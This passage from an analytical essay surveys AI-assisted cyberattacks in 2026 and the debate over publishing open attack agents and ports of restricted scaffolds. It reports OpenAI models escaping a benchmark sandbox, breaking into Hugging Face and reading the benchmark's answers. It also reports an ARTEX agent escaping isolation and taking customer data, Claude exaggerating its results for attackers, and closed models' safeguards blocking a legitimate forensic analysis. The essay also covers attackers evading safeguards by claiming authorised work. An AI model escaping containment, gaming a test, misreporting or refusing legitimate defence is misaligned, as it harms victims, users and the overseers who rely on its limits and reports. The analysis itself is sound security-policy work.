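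Government estimates of the delay are similar. CAISI, part of NIST, assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST put the model about four months behind the leading US systems. That fits Anthropic's results well, since GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview and came out about four months after it. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Four to five months therefore looks like a fair estimate for exploits, and a laboratory that restricts a similar model today shouldn't count on much longer.

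For other tasks the head start was shorter or didn't exist. Public models could recognise the FreeBSD flaw on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.6 could find the OpenBSD flaw if given the right file. Mythos Preview gave defenders a clearer advantage in proving that a flaw was dangerous, which helped them decide what to repair first.

By the summer, companies were selling public access to closed models that could build full exploits, but with safeguards meant to block such requests. UK AISI and CAISI switched off these safeguards for their tests. Attackers who could get past the safeguards would not have needed to wait for GLM-5.3, so the head start might have ended earlier for them.

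For others it may have lasted a little longer, because GLM-5.3 needs expensive hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that running it well takes about eight Nvidia H200 processors, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or around $30 an hour to rent. At its estimated speed, 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That assumes the machine produces only 100 tokens a second in total, but such a machine can normally answer many requests at once, at a much lower cost per token. The $20.40 exploit is a better guide to what one attempt may cost with the smaller model, at least for someone willing to send the work to Z.ai's own service.

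An exploit is also only one part of most attacks on an organisation. The attacker usually has to move from machine to machine, find useful data and avoid losing access. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately made a complete attack possible.

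The security company Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks. The Straits Times reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a separate test whose scenarios were not identical. Open-weight models had roughly caught up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, but by then the leading closed models could do considerably more.

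## What attackers and defenders have done with open security agents

Benchmarks such as ExploitBench measure what a model can do, but attackers and defenders have also used open security agents on real systems. These agents are published scaffolds that let a language model run tools for probing and attacking computers. Authors usually publish them for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

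Most of the agents that investigators have identified in attacks are original programs, not ports. None of the best-documented cases involves a known port of the Mythos Preview scaffold, so these cases are only indirect evidence about how dangerous ports are. They do show how people have used published agents that can attack software.

### HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI

Security companies warned about three such tools between September 2025 and March 2026, with very different amounts of evidence.

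HexStrike AI lets models such as Claude and GPT operate more than 150 existing security tools. On 26 August 2025, Citrix disclosed three flaws in NetScaler, its equipment for managing network traffic. Within 12 hours, people on criminal forums were discussing how to use HexStrike to exploit them, according to Check Point Research's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025). Some claimed to have broken in, and others offered to sell lists of devices that looked vulnerable. Check Point Research did not confirm these claims or identify a victim. Even a confirmed breach that week would not have shown that HexStrike had helped, because attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws.

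A public database of AI incidents nevertheless recorded the forum posts as breaches. Its AI-generated entry, OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), states that the tool's use resulted in "real-world security breaches".

Better evidence came in 2026, when Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that APT31, a Chinese state hacking group, had tried HexStrike with Google's Gemini model against targets in the United States. In October Google also said it had come across HexStrike while investigating intrusions, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*. These findings don't show how many organisations attackers harmed with HexStrike.

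Villager, which a Chinese group called Cyberspike published in July 2025, connects DeepSeek's models to common attack tools. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads in two months. They had some reason to be suspicious, because an earlier Cyberspike product contained a well-known program for spying on other people's computers. They describe Villager as in active use because someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware. But an upload shows only that someone had a copy, and they name no victim.

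The evidence for CyberStrikeAI is stronger. Amazon had found a server attacking FortiGate devices, which protect company networks. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* reports that the same server was running CyberStrikeAI and exchanging traffic with FortiGate devices. The attacker broke into more than 600 of these devices in 55 countries and also used Claude and DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News (2026). Nobody has shown how many of these break-ins depended on CyberStrikeAI. Team Cymru saw the tool at 20 other internet addresses in January and February 2026, but some of those users may have been testing systems with permission.

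### ARTEX and Cairn

By the autumn of 2026, investigators had tied open agents to many successful attacks. The most widely reported agent was ARTEX, which a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published on 26 July. A user sets a goal, and ARTEX's AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) says that attackers began using it within weeks. On 7 October the security company CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a finance company in South Korea.

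The author then denied any involvement and withdrew the code, but GitHub users had already made more than 12,000 forks. By late November the company Infrawatch had found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. Withdrawing a published agent, like withdrawing published weights, evidently does not stop copies from spreading.

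On 25 November Microsoft named six groups that had added ARTEX to their tools, some of them working for China or North Korea. The six include Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight US telecommunications companies, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The European Commission had to shut down two staff applications after an attack with ARTEX, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using*.

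Attackers have also adopted Cairn, whose developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) covers an investigation by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found that one person or a small team had used Cairn against chip companies, defence bodies and human rights groups, probably to spy for China. The attackers reached more than a million member records at a US teachers' union.

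Investigators have published figures for several campaigns in 2026:

| Campaign | Open agent | Targets | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, reported in July | Hermes | More than 460 | 3 |
| The suspected spying that Unit 42 investigated, August and September | Cairn | At least 19 organisations | 10 |
| VAPOR PANDA, a group linked to China, over 11 days | ARTEX | More than 200 organisations | 9 |
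| Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state | ARTEX | More than 2,250 organisations' Microsoft accounts | "Many", with no number |
| Thefts from online shops | Cairn, Hermes and Strix | No total | At least 27 companies |

The success rates range from less than 1% in the first campaign to more than half in the second, but they measure different things. Unit 42 could read the attackers' own records for both of those campaigns. CrowdStrike counted only the nine organisations where it had confirmed that VAPOR PANDA was active after getting in, so the true number may be higher. The attackers also chose different targets. The first campaign mixed manual and automated methods, and a Unit 42 director said in IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign* that "they weren't very successful".

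In reports of Storm-0940's attack on ConnectWise, a company that supplies software to IT providers, attempts can easily be mistaken for successful break-ins. Microsoft wrote that the group had used ARTEX to try to sign in to accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, and that most of the targeting had failed. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* points out that the news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" those organisations. Counts of sign-ins are even more misleading. In one five-day period, the group's servers produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins on only 327 accounts at eight organisations.

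Most of the attacks used familiar weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws. Unit 42 concluded that AI let one person run more attacks but did not make the attacks more complex. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an attack on East Asian universities that used a previously unknown flaw. Amazon found that agents running on Cairn had failed for nearly a day before they discovered the flaw in a medical imaging program and used it to get in. The attacker had given them only a list of addresses and a goal.

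People usually gave the agents more help than that. An operator guided VAPOR PANDA's agents at important points, and Unit 42's attackers had supplied Cairn with passwords for one target in advance.

Attackers don't need an agent made for security work. In July someone broke into Taiwanese government systems with a tool built from Hermes and OpenClaw, two general-purpose open agents. The attacker compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Suspected China-linked hackers used AI*.

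### A similar campaign with a closed model

Attackers had already run such a campaign with a closed model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Claude mostly used common open-source tools. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, though Claude sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work.

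The campaign closely resembled the one that Unit 42 later found. In both, the attackers told a model that they were doing authorised security work and had it direct ordinary attack tools against a few dozen targets at most. The attackers in the Unit 42 case ran 13 of their 25 operations on GLM-5.2 and 12 on two DeepSeek models, and none of the three models refused.

The main difference was how much control the model's owner had. Anthropic could examine the group's requests, close its accounts and warn the targets. ARTEX can connect to almost any model, including open-weight models whose safeguards have been removed. Microsoft therefore warned that no single provider can see all of ARTEX's activity or stop it, as Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports.

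Many attacks fall between these two cases. APT31 combined an open tool with Gemini, and the FortiGate attacker used Claude as well as CyberStrikeAI. Google and Anthropic could cut those attackers off, but the attackers could then switch to another model.

### Open agents in defence

The largest public effort to build open agents for defence was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, in August 2025, the seven remaining systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. Four of the systems were published that month, and DARPA said the others would follow. These contest results don't show how many flaws people have fixed with the systems since they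 became public.

Other defensive results are hard to credit to open agents. Visa's scaffold, published in July 2026, is meant to find flaws, fix them and check the fixes, but ndurner doesn't say how many flaws it has fixed. In May curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, reported the most confirmed flaws since the project's first security audit in 2016. He credited AI tools other than Mythos Preview, but those could include both open and closed tools. The security consultancy Least Authority found six serious flaws in software for the cryptocurrency Zcash, but it used closed models and an unreleased toolkit.

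WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, started using ARTEX to look for weaknesses in its own systems after the agent broke into one of its internal sales applications. The agent had escaped from an isolated environment where a researcher was testing it. The researcher told WorkOS and deleted the customer data that the agent had taken.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented defensive use of an open-weight model followed a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to analyse records of the attack with leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Claude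 Fable.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, carried out the intrusion. OpenAI had been testing them on the ExploitGym benchmark. According to SANS, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking tasks and placed them in an isolated environment with very limited network access. The models escaped, broke into Hugging Face and read the benchmark's answers. OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

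The incident is therefore evidence that open-weight models are useful for defense, but it provides little evidence about attacks with open agents. It is also only one case, reported by Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models. A closed model could have done the same analysis if its owner had exempted Hugging Face from the safeguards, but Hugging Face would have had to send the sensitive records to another company.

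### Black October

So many serious security problems became public in October 2026 that people in the field called the month "Black October". Some were newly found flaws and others were attacks. Only a few had a known connection to open agents.

The most alarming flaws, known as PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take over a web server. They were in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of the websites whose language outsiders can identify. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that two companies had found them. Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's security company Wiz used its own, so the discovery came from restricted systems, not ports.

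Someone leaked details of the attack before a patch was ready. Cloudflare then saw attempts to exploit the flaws rise from thousands to millions. Some attackers may have used open agents, but Cloudflare's count doesn't identify their tools. A team led by OpenAI developed the fixes, which came out on 21 October, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84*.

Microsoft fixed a record 1,400-plus flaws that month and credited AI with finding so many. The Center for AI Safety reports that many of the discoveries apparently came from Claude, another closed model. When the fixes came out, attackers were known to be exploiting only one of the flaws. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Microsoft had disclosed more than 4,000 flaws since January, but the US government had added only 26 flaws in Microsoft products to its list of flaws that attackers have exploited.

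One problem that month came from an ordinary mistake, not from AI. The Indian company eMudhra issues certificates that let browsers confirm a website's identity. In April 2025 it had generated several of its secret keys so badly that anyone could work them out, and one was the number 4. The mistake went unnoticed for a year and a half.

The ConnectWise attack, which Microsoft attributes to Storm-0940 and ARTEX, has the clearest connection to an open agent. Reuters reported on 19 October that a criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies, but the account of that report in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter doesn't name the agents. None of these events is known to be connected to a port of a restricted AI system.

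Security companies disagree about how much attacks increased. LB.ua's *Компанії з кібербезпеки відмовляють жертвам хакерів через різке зростання ШІ-атак* (2026) summarises the answers Reuters received from 16 security, technology and insurance companies. Most had seen 30% to 100% more attacks in October than a year earlier or in other months of 2026. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year because its staff were fully occupied. But Sophos and Huntress had no more cases than a year before, and Rapid7 saw 41% more attacks, although critical ones did not increase.

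These answers could all be accurate, since the companies have different customers and may define an attack differently. A rise in attacks also wouldn't show which tools the attackers used.

### Gaps in the record

Download and fork counts are poor measures of misuse, although they are the easiest figures to collect. Some of Villager's 10,030 downloads could have come from researchers, curious programmers and automated systems that copy every new package. The same person may also download a tool several times, and one copy is enough to attack hundreds of organisations.

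Much of what investigators know also comes from attackers' mistakes. Amazon found a Cairn control page that had no password, and the company NorForge found more than 20 others. Unit 42 learned about the July campaign because the attacker's own agent accidentally made its files public. Amazon has also set up decoys that imitate AI model services, and some ARTEX agents sent these decoys records of their own attacks. These methods mostly catch careless attackers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on a private, well-secured machine leaves no records with a model provider, and the victim may never learn that an AI agent was involved.

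The agents found so far are also fairly easy to notice. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and generate a lot of traffic. If some attackers have made quieter versions, the published cases will underrepresent them.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products. Straiker, which employed Regalado and Rousseau, advertised its products for securing AI agents alongside their warning about Villager. Microsoft's advice on ARTEX includes turning on a feature of its own security product. These companies have a reason to publicise alarming cases and describe them dramatically, even if their reports are true. Confirmation from a victim is therefore valuable. WorkOS confirmed the break-in to its sales application, and ConnectWise said that the evidence, including some from Microsoft, pointed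 to a group aligned with the Chinese state.

Adding up the published cases could also count some attacks twice, because each security company uses its own names for hacking groups. CrowdStrike's VAPOR PANDA might be one of the six groups on Microsoft's list.

Successful defensive uses may be even harder to count than attacks, because a company that uses an open agent to repair its private software has little reason to tell anyone about the flaws.

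## Does publishing a port add to the danger?

Attackers have used published security agents, but a list of attacks can't show how many would have happened without a particular tool. Judging whether publishing a port does harm means estimating what attackers and defenders would have done if it had stayed private. Researchers have developed several ways to reason about this, mostly for open-weight models and scientific papers, and these methods don't all lead to the same conclusion.

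### The claim that a port adds little

The students who published OpenGPT-2 defended it by saying that many others could have built it. Almost any author of a port can make the same argument, which has three premises:

1. The author built the port from public information.
2. Anyone who wanted to misuse the port could have built it from the same information.
3. A release adds danger only if it lets people do harm that they couldn't have done otherwise.

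If all three are true, publishing the port adds no danger.

The last premise is the idea of marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a six-step procedure for open-weight models. The assessor names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states what remains uncertain. The paper checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered all six.

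They also applied the procedure to two threats and reached different conclusions. They found that open image models added considerable risk of fake sexual images, because people with little skill could adapt the models to depict a particular person. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had fuzzers and other tools, and defenders could use the new models too.

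Kapoor and colleagues made their judgement about software flaws in February 2024, when they knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. The judgement also rests on their stated assumption that defenders will continue to have better tools than attackers. Project Glasswing's members did have better tools for some months in 2026, but many other defenders did not, and the release of GLM-5.3 later made a model of similar ability at building exploits available to everyone.

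The weakest premise in the argument that publishing a port adds no danger is usually that anyone could have built it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a publication helps some people much more than others. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to use the discovery but not to make it themselves.

Suppose 1,000 people would like to attack companies with a bug-finding scaffold. Fifty could build one from a published description, 250 could run a finished one but not build it, and 700 could do neither. Publishing a port saves the 50 some work and does nothing for the 700, but it gives the 250 a tool they lacked. These numbers are invented, but they show that a port could add more than a little to the danger even if the most dangerous attackers don't need it.

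Who benefits from a publication depends on what it contains. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new scientific idea matters most to capable groups that nearly had it, code helps less capable people, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. A port of a scaffold is code for an idea that is already public, so it mainly helps the less capable. As coding agents improve, more of these people will be able to build a port themselves, and the claim that anyone could have built it will become more accurate.

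If attackers could easily have built a port themselves, so could many defenders, which means its benefits are small too. An author who says that a port gives defenders something valuable and attackers nothing has to explain why defenders were less able to build it. Sometimes there is a good explanation. For example, the volunteers who maintain a small open-source project may have neither the time to write a scaffold nor anyone to fund the work.

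### Many small additions

Even if each port adds little danger, a series of them can add a lot. Suppose developers publish ten ports in a row, and each raises the number of successful attacks by 2% over the previous level. Each developer can truthfully call the increase small, but together the ports raise the number of successful attacks by about 22% (1.02¹⁰ ≈ 1.22).

Comparing each release with what is already public creates a problem, because every release becomes part of the baseline for the next. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) measures the risk of future open models against those already released, but it warns that the existence of one unsafe model doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

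Shevlane and Dafoe recommend that researchers ignore the possibility that someone else will publish the same thing, and instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This makes sense when only a few groups could publish and each watches the others, as in 2019, when Connor Leahy worried that releasing even a weak copy of GPT-2 would undermine his message about caution. It is less convincing for a developer whom nobody is watching. When evilsocket published a bug-finding scaffold in May 2026, withholding it would probably have changed very little, because Hardani's was already available and Anthropic's followed within days.

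The danger of a port can also grow after publication. A scaffold released in May could run GLM-5.3 by the end of August with little change to its code, so an author who had tested it only with the open-weight models available in May would have underestimated what it could do. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a similar mistake about GPT-2, which some people thought useless for propaganda because its text was hard to steer. Later models could write to a given title. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore advise researchers to assess the whole line of work that a publication belongs to.

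### When any one developer can publish

The danger depends on how many developers could publish a port as well as on the port itself, because once one of them publishes it, anyone can get it. If publishing would do more harm than good, the public is safe only as long as every one of these developers recognizes the danger.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how quickly this becomes unlikely. If each of N developers independently has a chance p of wrongly judging the port safe, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

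P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. None of them has to be careless or selfish for this to happen, because the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Auctions have the same structure. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) notes that the winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

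The figure of 64% depends on the developers making their mistakes independently. Real developers read the same announcements, use the same benchmarks and follow each other's work, so they will often be right or wrong together. In the table below, each developer still has a 5% chance of being wrong, and only the amount of shared judgement changes:

| How the 20 developers judge | Chance that at least one wrongly publishes |
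|---|---|
| Always independently | 64% |
| Half the time independently, half the time all alike | 35% |
| Always alike | 5% |

When the people who could publish a port tend to judge alike, a wrong publication is less likely, but a vote is also less effective at preventing one. Bostrom and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that the people who could act hold a majority vote and accept the result. With 20 independent judges, the chance that a majority is wrong is less than one in a billion. If all 20 rely on the same misleading benchmark, a vote is no more reliable than asking one of them.

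The 5% figure may also be too low for people who have already built a port. Bostrom and colleagues mention that some people never acquire the ability to do something because they decided it would be a bad idea. A developer who thought a Mythos-like scaffold too dangerous would probably not have written one, so those who have one to publish are mostly people who were less worried from the start. Developers may also want recognition, which the model leaves out. Claw-code received 100,000 stars in a day, which gave the next developer a strong incentive.

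Developers who know about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to each other, by demanding a larger margin of safety when more people could publish. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the developers' estimates of a port's value are typically off by one unit. A developer who is the only one able to publish should do so whenever the estimate is above 0. If two people could publish, each should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and if four could, above 1. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also argues that the curse doesn't affect every kind of agent.

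### Wrongly withholding

All of this assumes that publication would do more harm than good. If it would do more good than harm, it helps that any one developer can publish. Even if each of the 20 developers had a 50% chance of wrongly keeping the port private, all of them would do so only about once in a million cases, again assuming that they judge independently.

Too much is likely to be withheld when a single refusal can stop a release. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If a beneficial release needed the consent of 20 people, and each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly refusing, it would have about a 64% chance of being blocked.

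The owner of a restricted system can veto its release. If the owner is wrong to withhold the system, the mistake stands until someone else builds a port. The open versions of AlphaFold 3 corrected what many scientists saw as such a mistake.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes the broader case for people who act without permission. It relies partly on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. But they also argue that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were so deferential that some extra boldness was useful. They think the curse may be a greater danger in modern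 science, which rewards originality.

The older ports fit the essay's view fairly well, since nobody has linked OpenGPT-2 or the AlphaFold 3 ports to serious harm. But those systems were probably not very dangerous, so their history doesn't show how well independent developers would judge a dangerous one.

### Software flaws and viruses

Publishing a method helps both attackers and defenders, and Shevlane and Dafoe try to work out which effect is larger. For both groups, they ask who would have had the knowledge anyway and who can use it. For defenders, they also ask whether a good defence exists, how many people will work on it, and how hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it.

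A programmer can often repair a software flaw within weeks, the repair usually removes the problem completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of computers. This is a large part of the case for coordinated disclosure.

Other fields have no equivalent of a software update. Scientists still have no vaccine for HIV, so learning how to make a similar virus would help an attacker much more than a doctor. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. A design for a centrifuge that enriches uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear bomb.

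Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. This reasoning applies to GPT-2 and its copies, but much less to a port that finds bugs, which is also a product of AI research but targets programs that people can repair.

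Even so, software flaws don't always get fixed. Maintainers had patched only about 6% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May 2026, and many of the year's attackers got in through old flaws whose patches the victims had never installed. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that defenders have to deal with every flaw, while an attacker needs only one.

### An example with numbers

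Suppose a developer publishes a bug-finding port six weeks before someone else would have published an equivalent. All the numbers are invented. In each of the six weeks:

- attackers who couldn't have built the tool use it to carry out 4 successful attacks (A)
- defenders who couldn't have built it find 50 flaws (F)
- maintainers and users fix 60% of these flaws before attackers exploit them (r)
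- each flaw, if nobody had fixed it, would have led to 0.2 attacks on average (v), because attackers would have exploited one flaw in 100 and used it 20 times.

The port then adds 6 × 4 = 24 attacks and prevents 6 × 50 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 36, which leaves 12 fewer attacks than if the developer had waited. For a port that arrives T weeks early,

change in attacks = T × (A − F × r × v)

The table changes one assumption at a time:

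| Assumption | Attacks added | Attacks prevented | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 24 | 36 | 12 fewer |
| The port arrives 12 weeks early | 48 | 72 | 24 fewer |
| Attackers carry out 8 attacks a week | 48 | 36 | 12 more |
| Each flaw would have led to 0.1 attacks | 24 | 18 | 6 more |
| People fix only 6% of the flaws in time | 24 | 3.6 | About 20 more |

The number of weeks never changes whether a port does more good than harm, because it multiplies the harm and the benefit equally. That someone else would have published the port soon is therefore a reason to think it matters little, but not a reason to think it does more good than harm.

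In this example, the share of flaws that people fix in time matters most. The port prevents more attacks than it adds only if that share is above 40%. A browser company that updates its users automatically might manage that, but a volunteer project with a long list of unread reports might not. Publishing the port could also lower the share, because all the new bug-finders would send their reports, including false alarms, to the same few maintainers.

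A port that finds flaws but doesn't build exploits should lead to fewer attacks than one that does both, and defenders would still find most of the same flaws. If attackers carried out 2 attacks a week instead of 4, people would have to fix only 20% of the flaws for the port to reduce attacks overall.

Counting attacks is a poor way to measure biological risk, because a single event could do more harm than all the others combined. If publishing a tool raised the chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people by one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would rise by 1,000. If it raised the chance by one in a million, the expected number would rise by 10. No experiment can distinguish between such small probabilities, so people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish.

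### The argument over openness in 2026

The public argument in 2026 was mainly about open-weight models, but much of it also applies to ports, except those that depend on a closed model whose owner can still block misuse.

*Model Panic*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that restricting Claude Mythos Preview controlled access to one model but not to the capability. It cites work by Vidoc and AISLE, and a Sakana AI system that reportedly matched Mythos by coordinating several other models. R Street also stresses the drawbacks of restriction. In June the US Commerce Department forced two newer Anthropic models offline worldwide for 18 days, which R Street believes encouraged customers to switch to Chinese models.

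The evidence for this is weaker than the essay suggests. The essay describes Vidoc's and AISLE's results as comparable to those of Mythos and credits them to open-weight models, but Vidoc used closed models, and neither company reproduced Mythos Preview's exploits. The essay also counts a restriction as a failure if it controls only who can use a capability easily, but ease of use is decisive for people in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

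In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe these abilities can be kept from malicious users.

On 24 July, after reports that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It had 77 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights after releasing them. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need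 comparable models, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

The break-in at Hugging Face that month seemed to support them, because the company investigated it with an open-weight model after closed models refused. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes Nvidia's argument that defenders who can't run advanced AI on their own machines are held back when speed matters most. The essay *When Guardrails Go Wrong* draws a similar lesson.

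Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied on 27 July that his company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. He worried most about biology, because an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence would take years to deliver.

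The letter states that openness helps defenders, but it leaves out what attackers gain and so doesn't claim that defenders gain more. Amodei raises a plausible worry about biology but gives no estimate for software. Neither side provides the numbers needed to settle the question for a bug-finding port.

Both sides also have money at stake. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, notes that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips, and that Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and cheap open models threaten that business. These interests are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but they don't justify dismissing them.

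Much of the remaining disagreement is about what to do until there is better evidence. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that governments should allow powerful open models unless there is strong evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. It warns that otherwise everyone will have to rent essential technology from a few companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that developers should show that a powerful model is safe before they release its weights, with more openness for models that pose less risk. It cautions that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety.

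NTIA's analysis shows that waiting for confident evidence is a problem because the evidence may arrive only after someone has released a dangerous model. But a developer can't prove that a model is harmless, so strictly requiring proof of safety could block almost any release. The two positions are closer in practice than in principle, because the AI Frontiers commentary would accept outside tests before release if they proved necessary.

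Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let everyone publish any open model under any circumstances and deal with catastrophic risks. This is convincing for threats that have no good defence after release. But for software, a law could also reduce the danger by getting flaws fixed faster.

Nathan Lambert writes about open models, and his publication signed the July letter. In April, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he opposed the alarm about open models but admitted that Mythos was a more complicated case than earlier ones. In the autumn he went further and wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had come out with open weights in April. He expected that attacks would have increased, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a completely new level of danger. His main evidence was that little had visibly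 changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

After the security crises of October, Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, that he largely stands by his view but is nervous about it. He expects an expensive and difficult change in how the industry maintains software, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for it. He still emphasises that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use one browser exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

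The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release only weakly support his claim about April, because Project Glasswing had by then given its first members a 20-week head start. If Mythos had been public from the start, attackers could have searched for the same flaws at the same time as the defenders. GLM-5.3's release shows roughly what happens when such a model becomes public after a head start, but nobody has seen what happens without one.

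## How labs, authors and governments decide what to release

People deciding whether to publish a port or a powerful model rarely have enough data to estimate its effects fully, so they rely on rules that vary between organisations. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that the industry had no common standard for releasing open-weight models, so one company could freely publish the kind of model that another considered too dangerous. Most of these rules are about papers or models, but they also affect ports, because a port needs a published description to copy, a model to run and a website to host it.

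### Delaying the paper

OpenEvolve, an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, came out six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. If Google had held back its white paper for six months, OpenEvolve would probably have come out about six months later.

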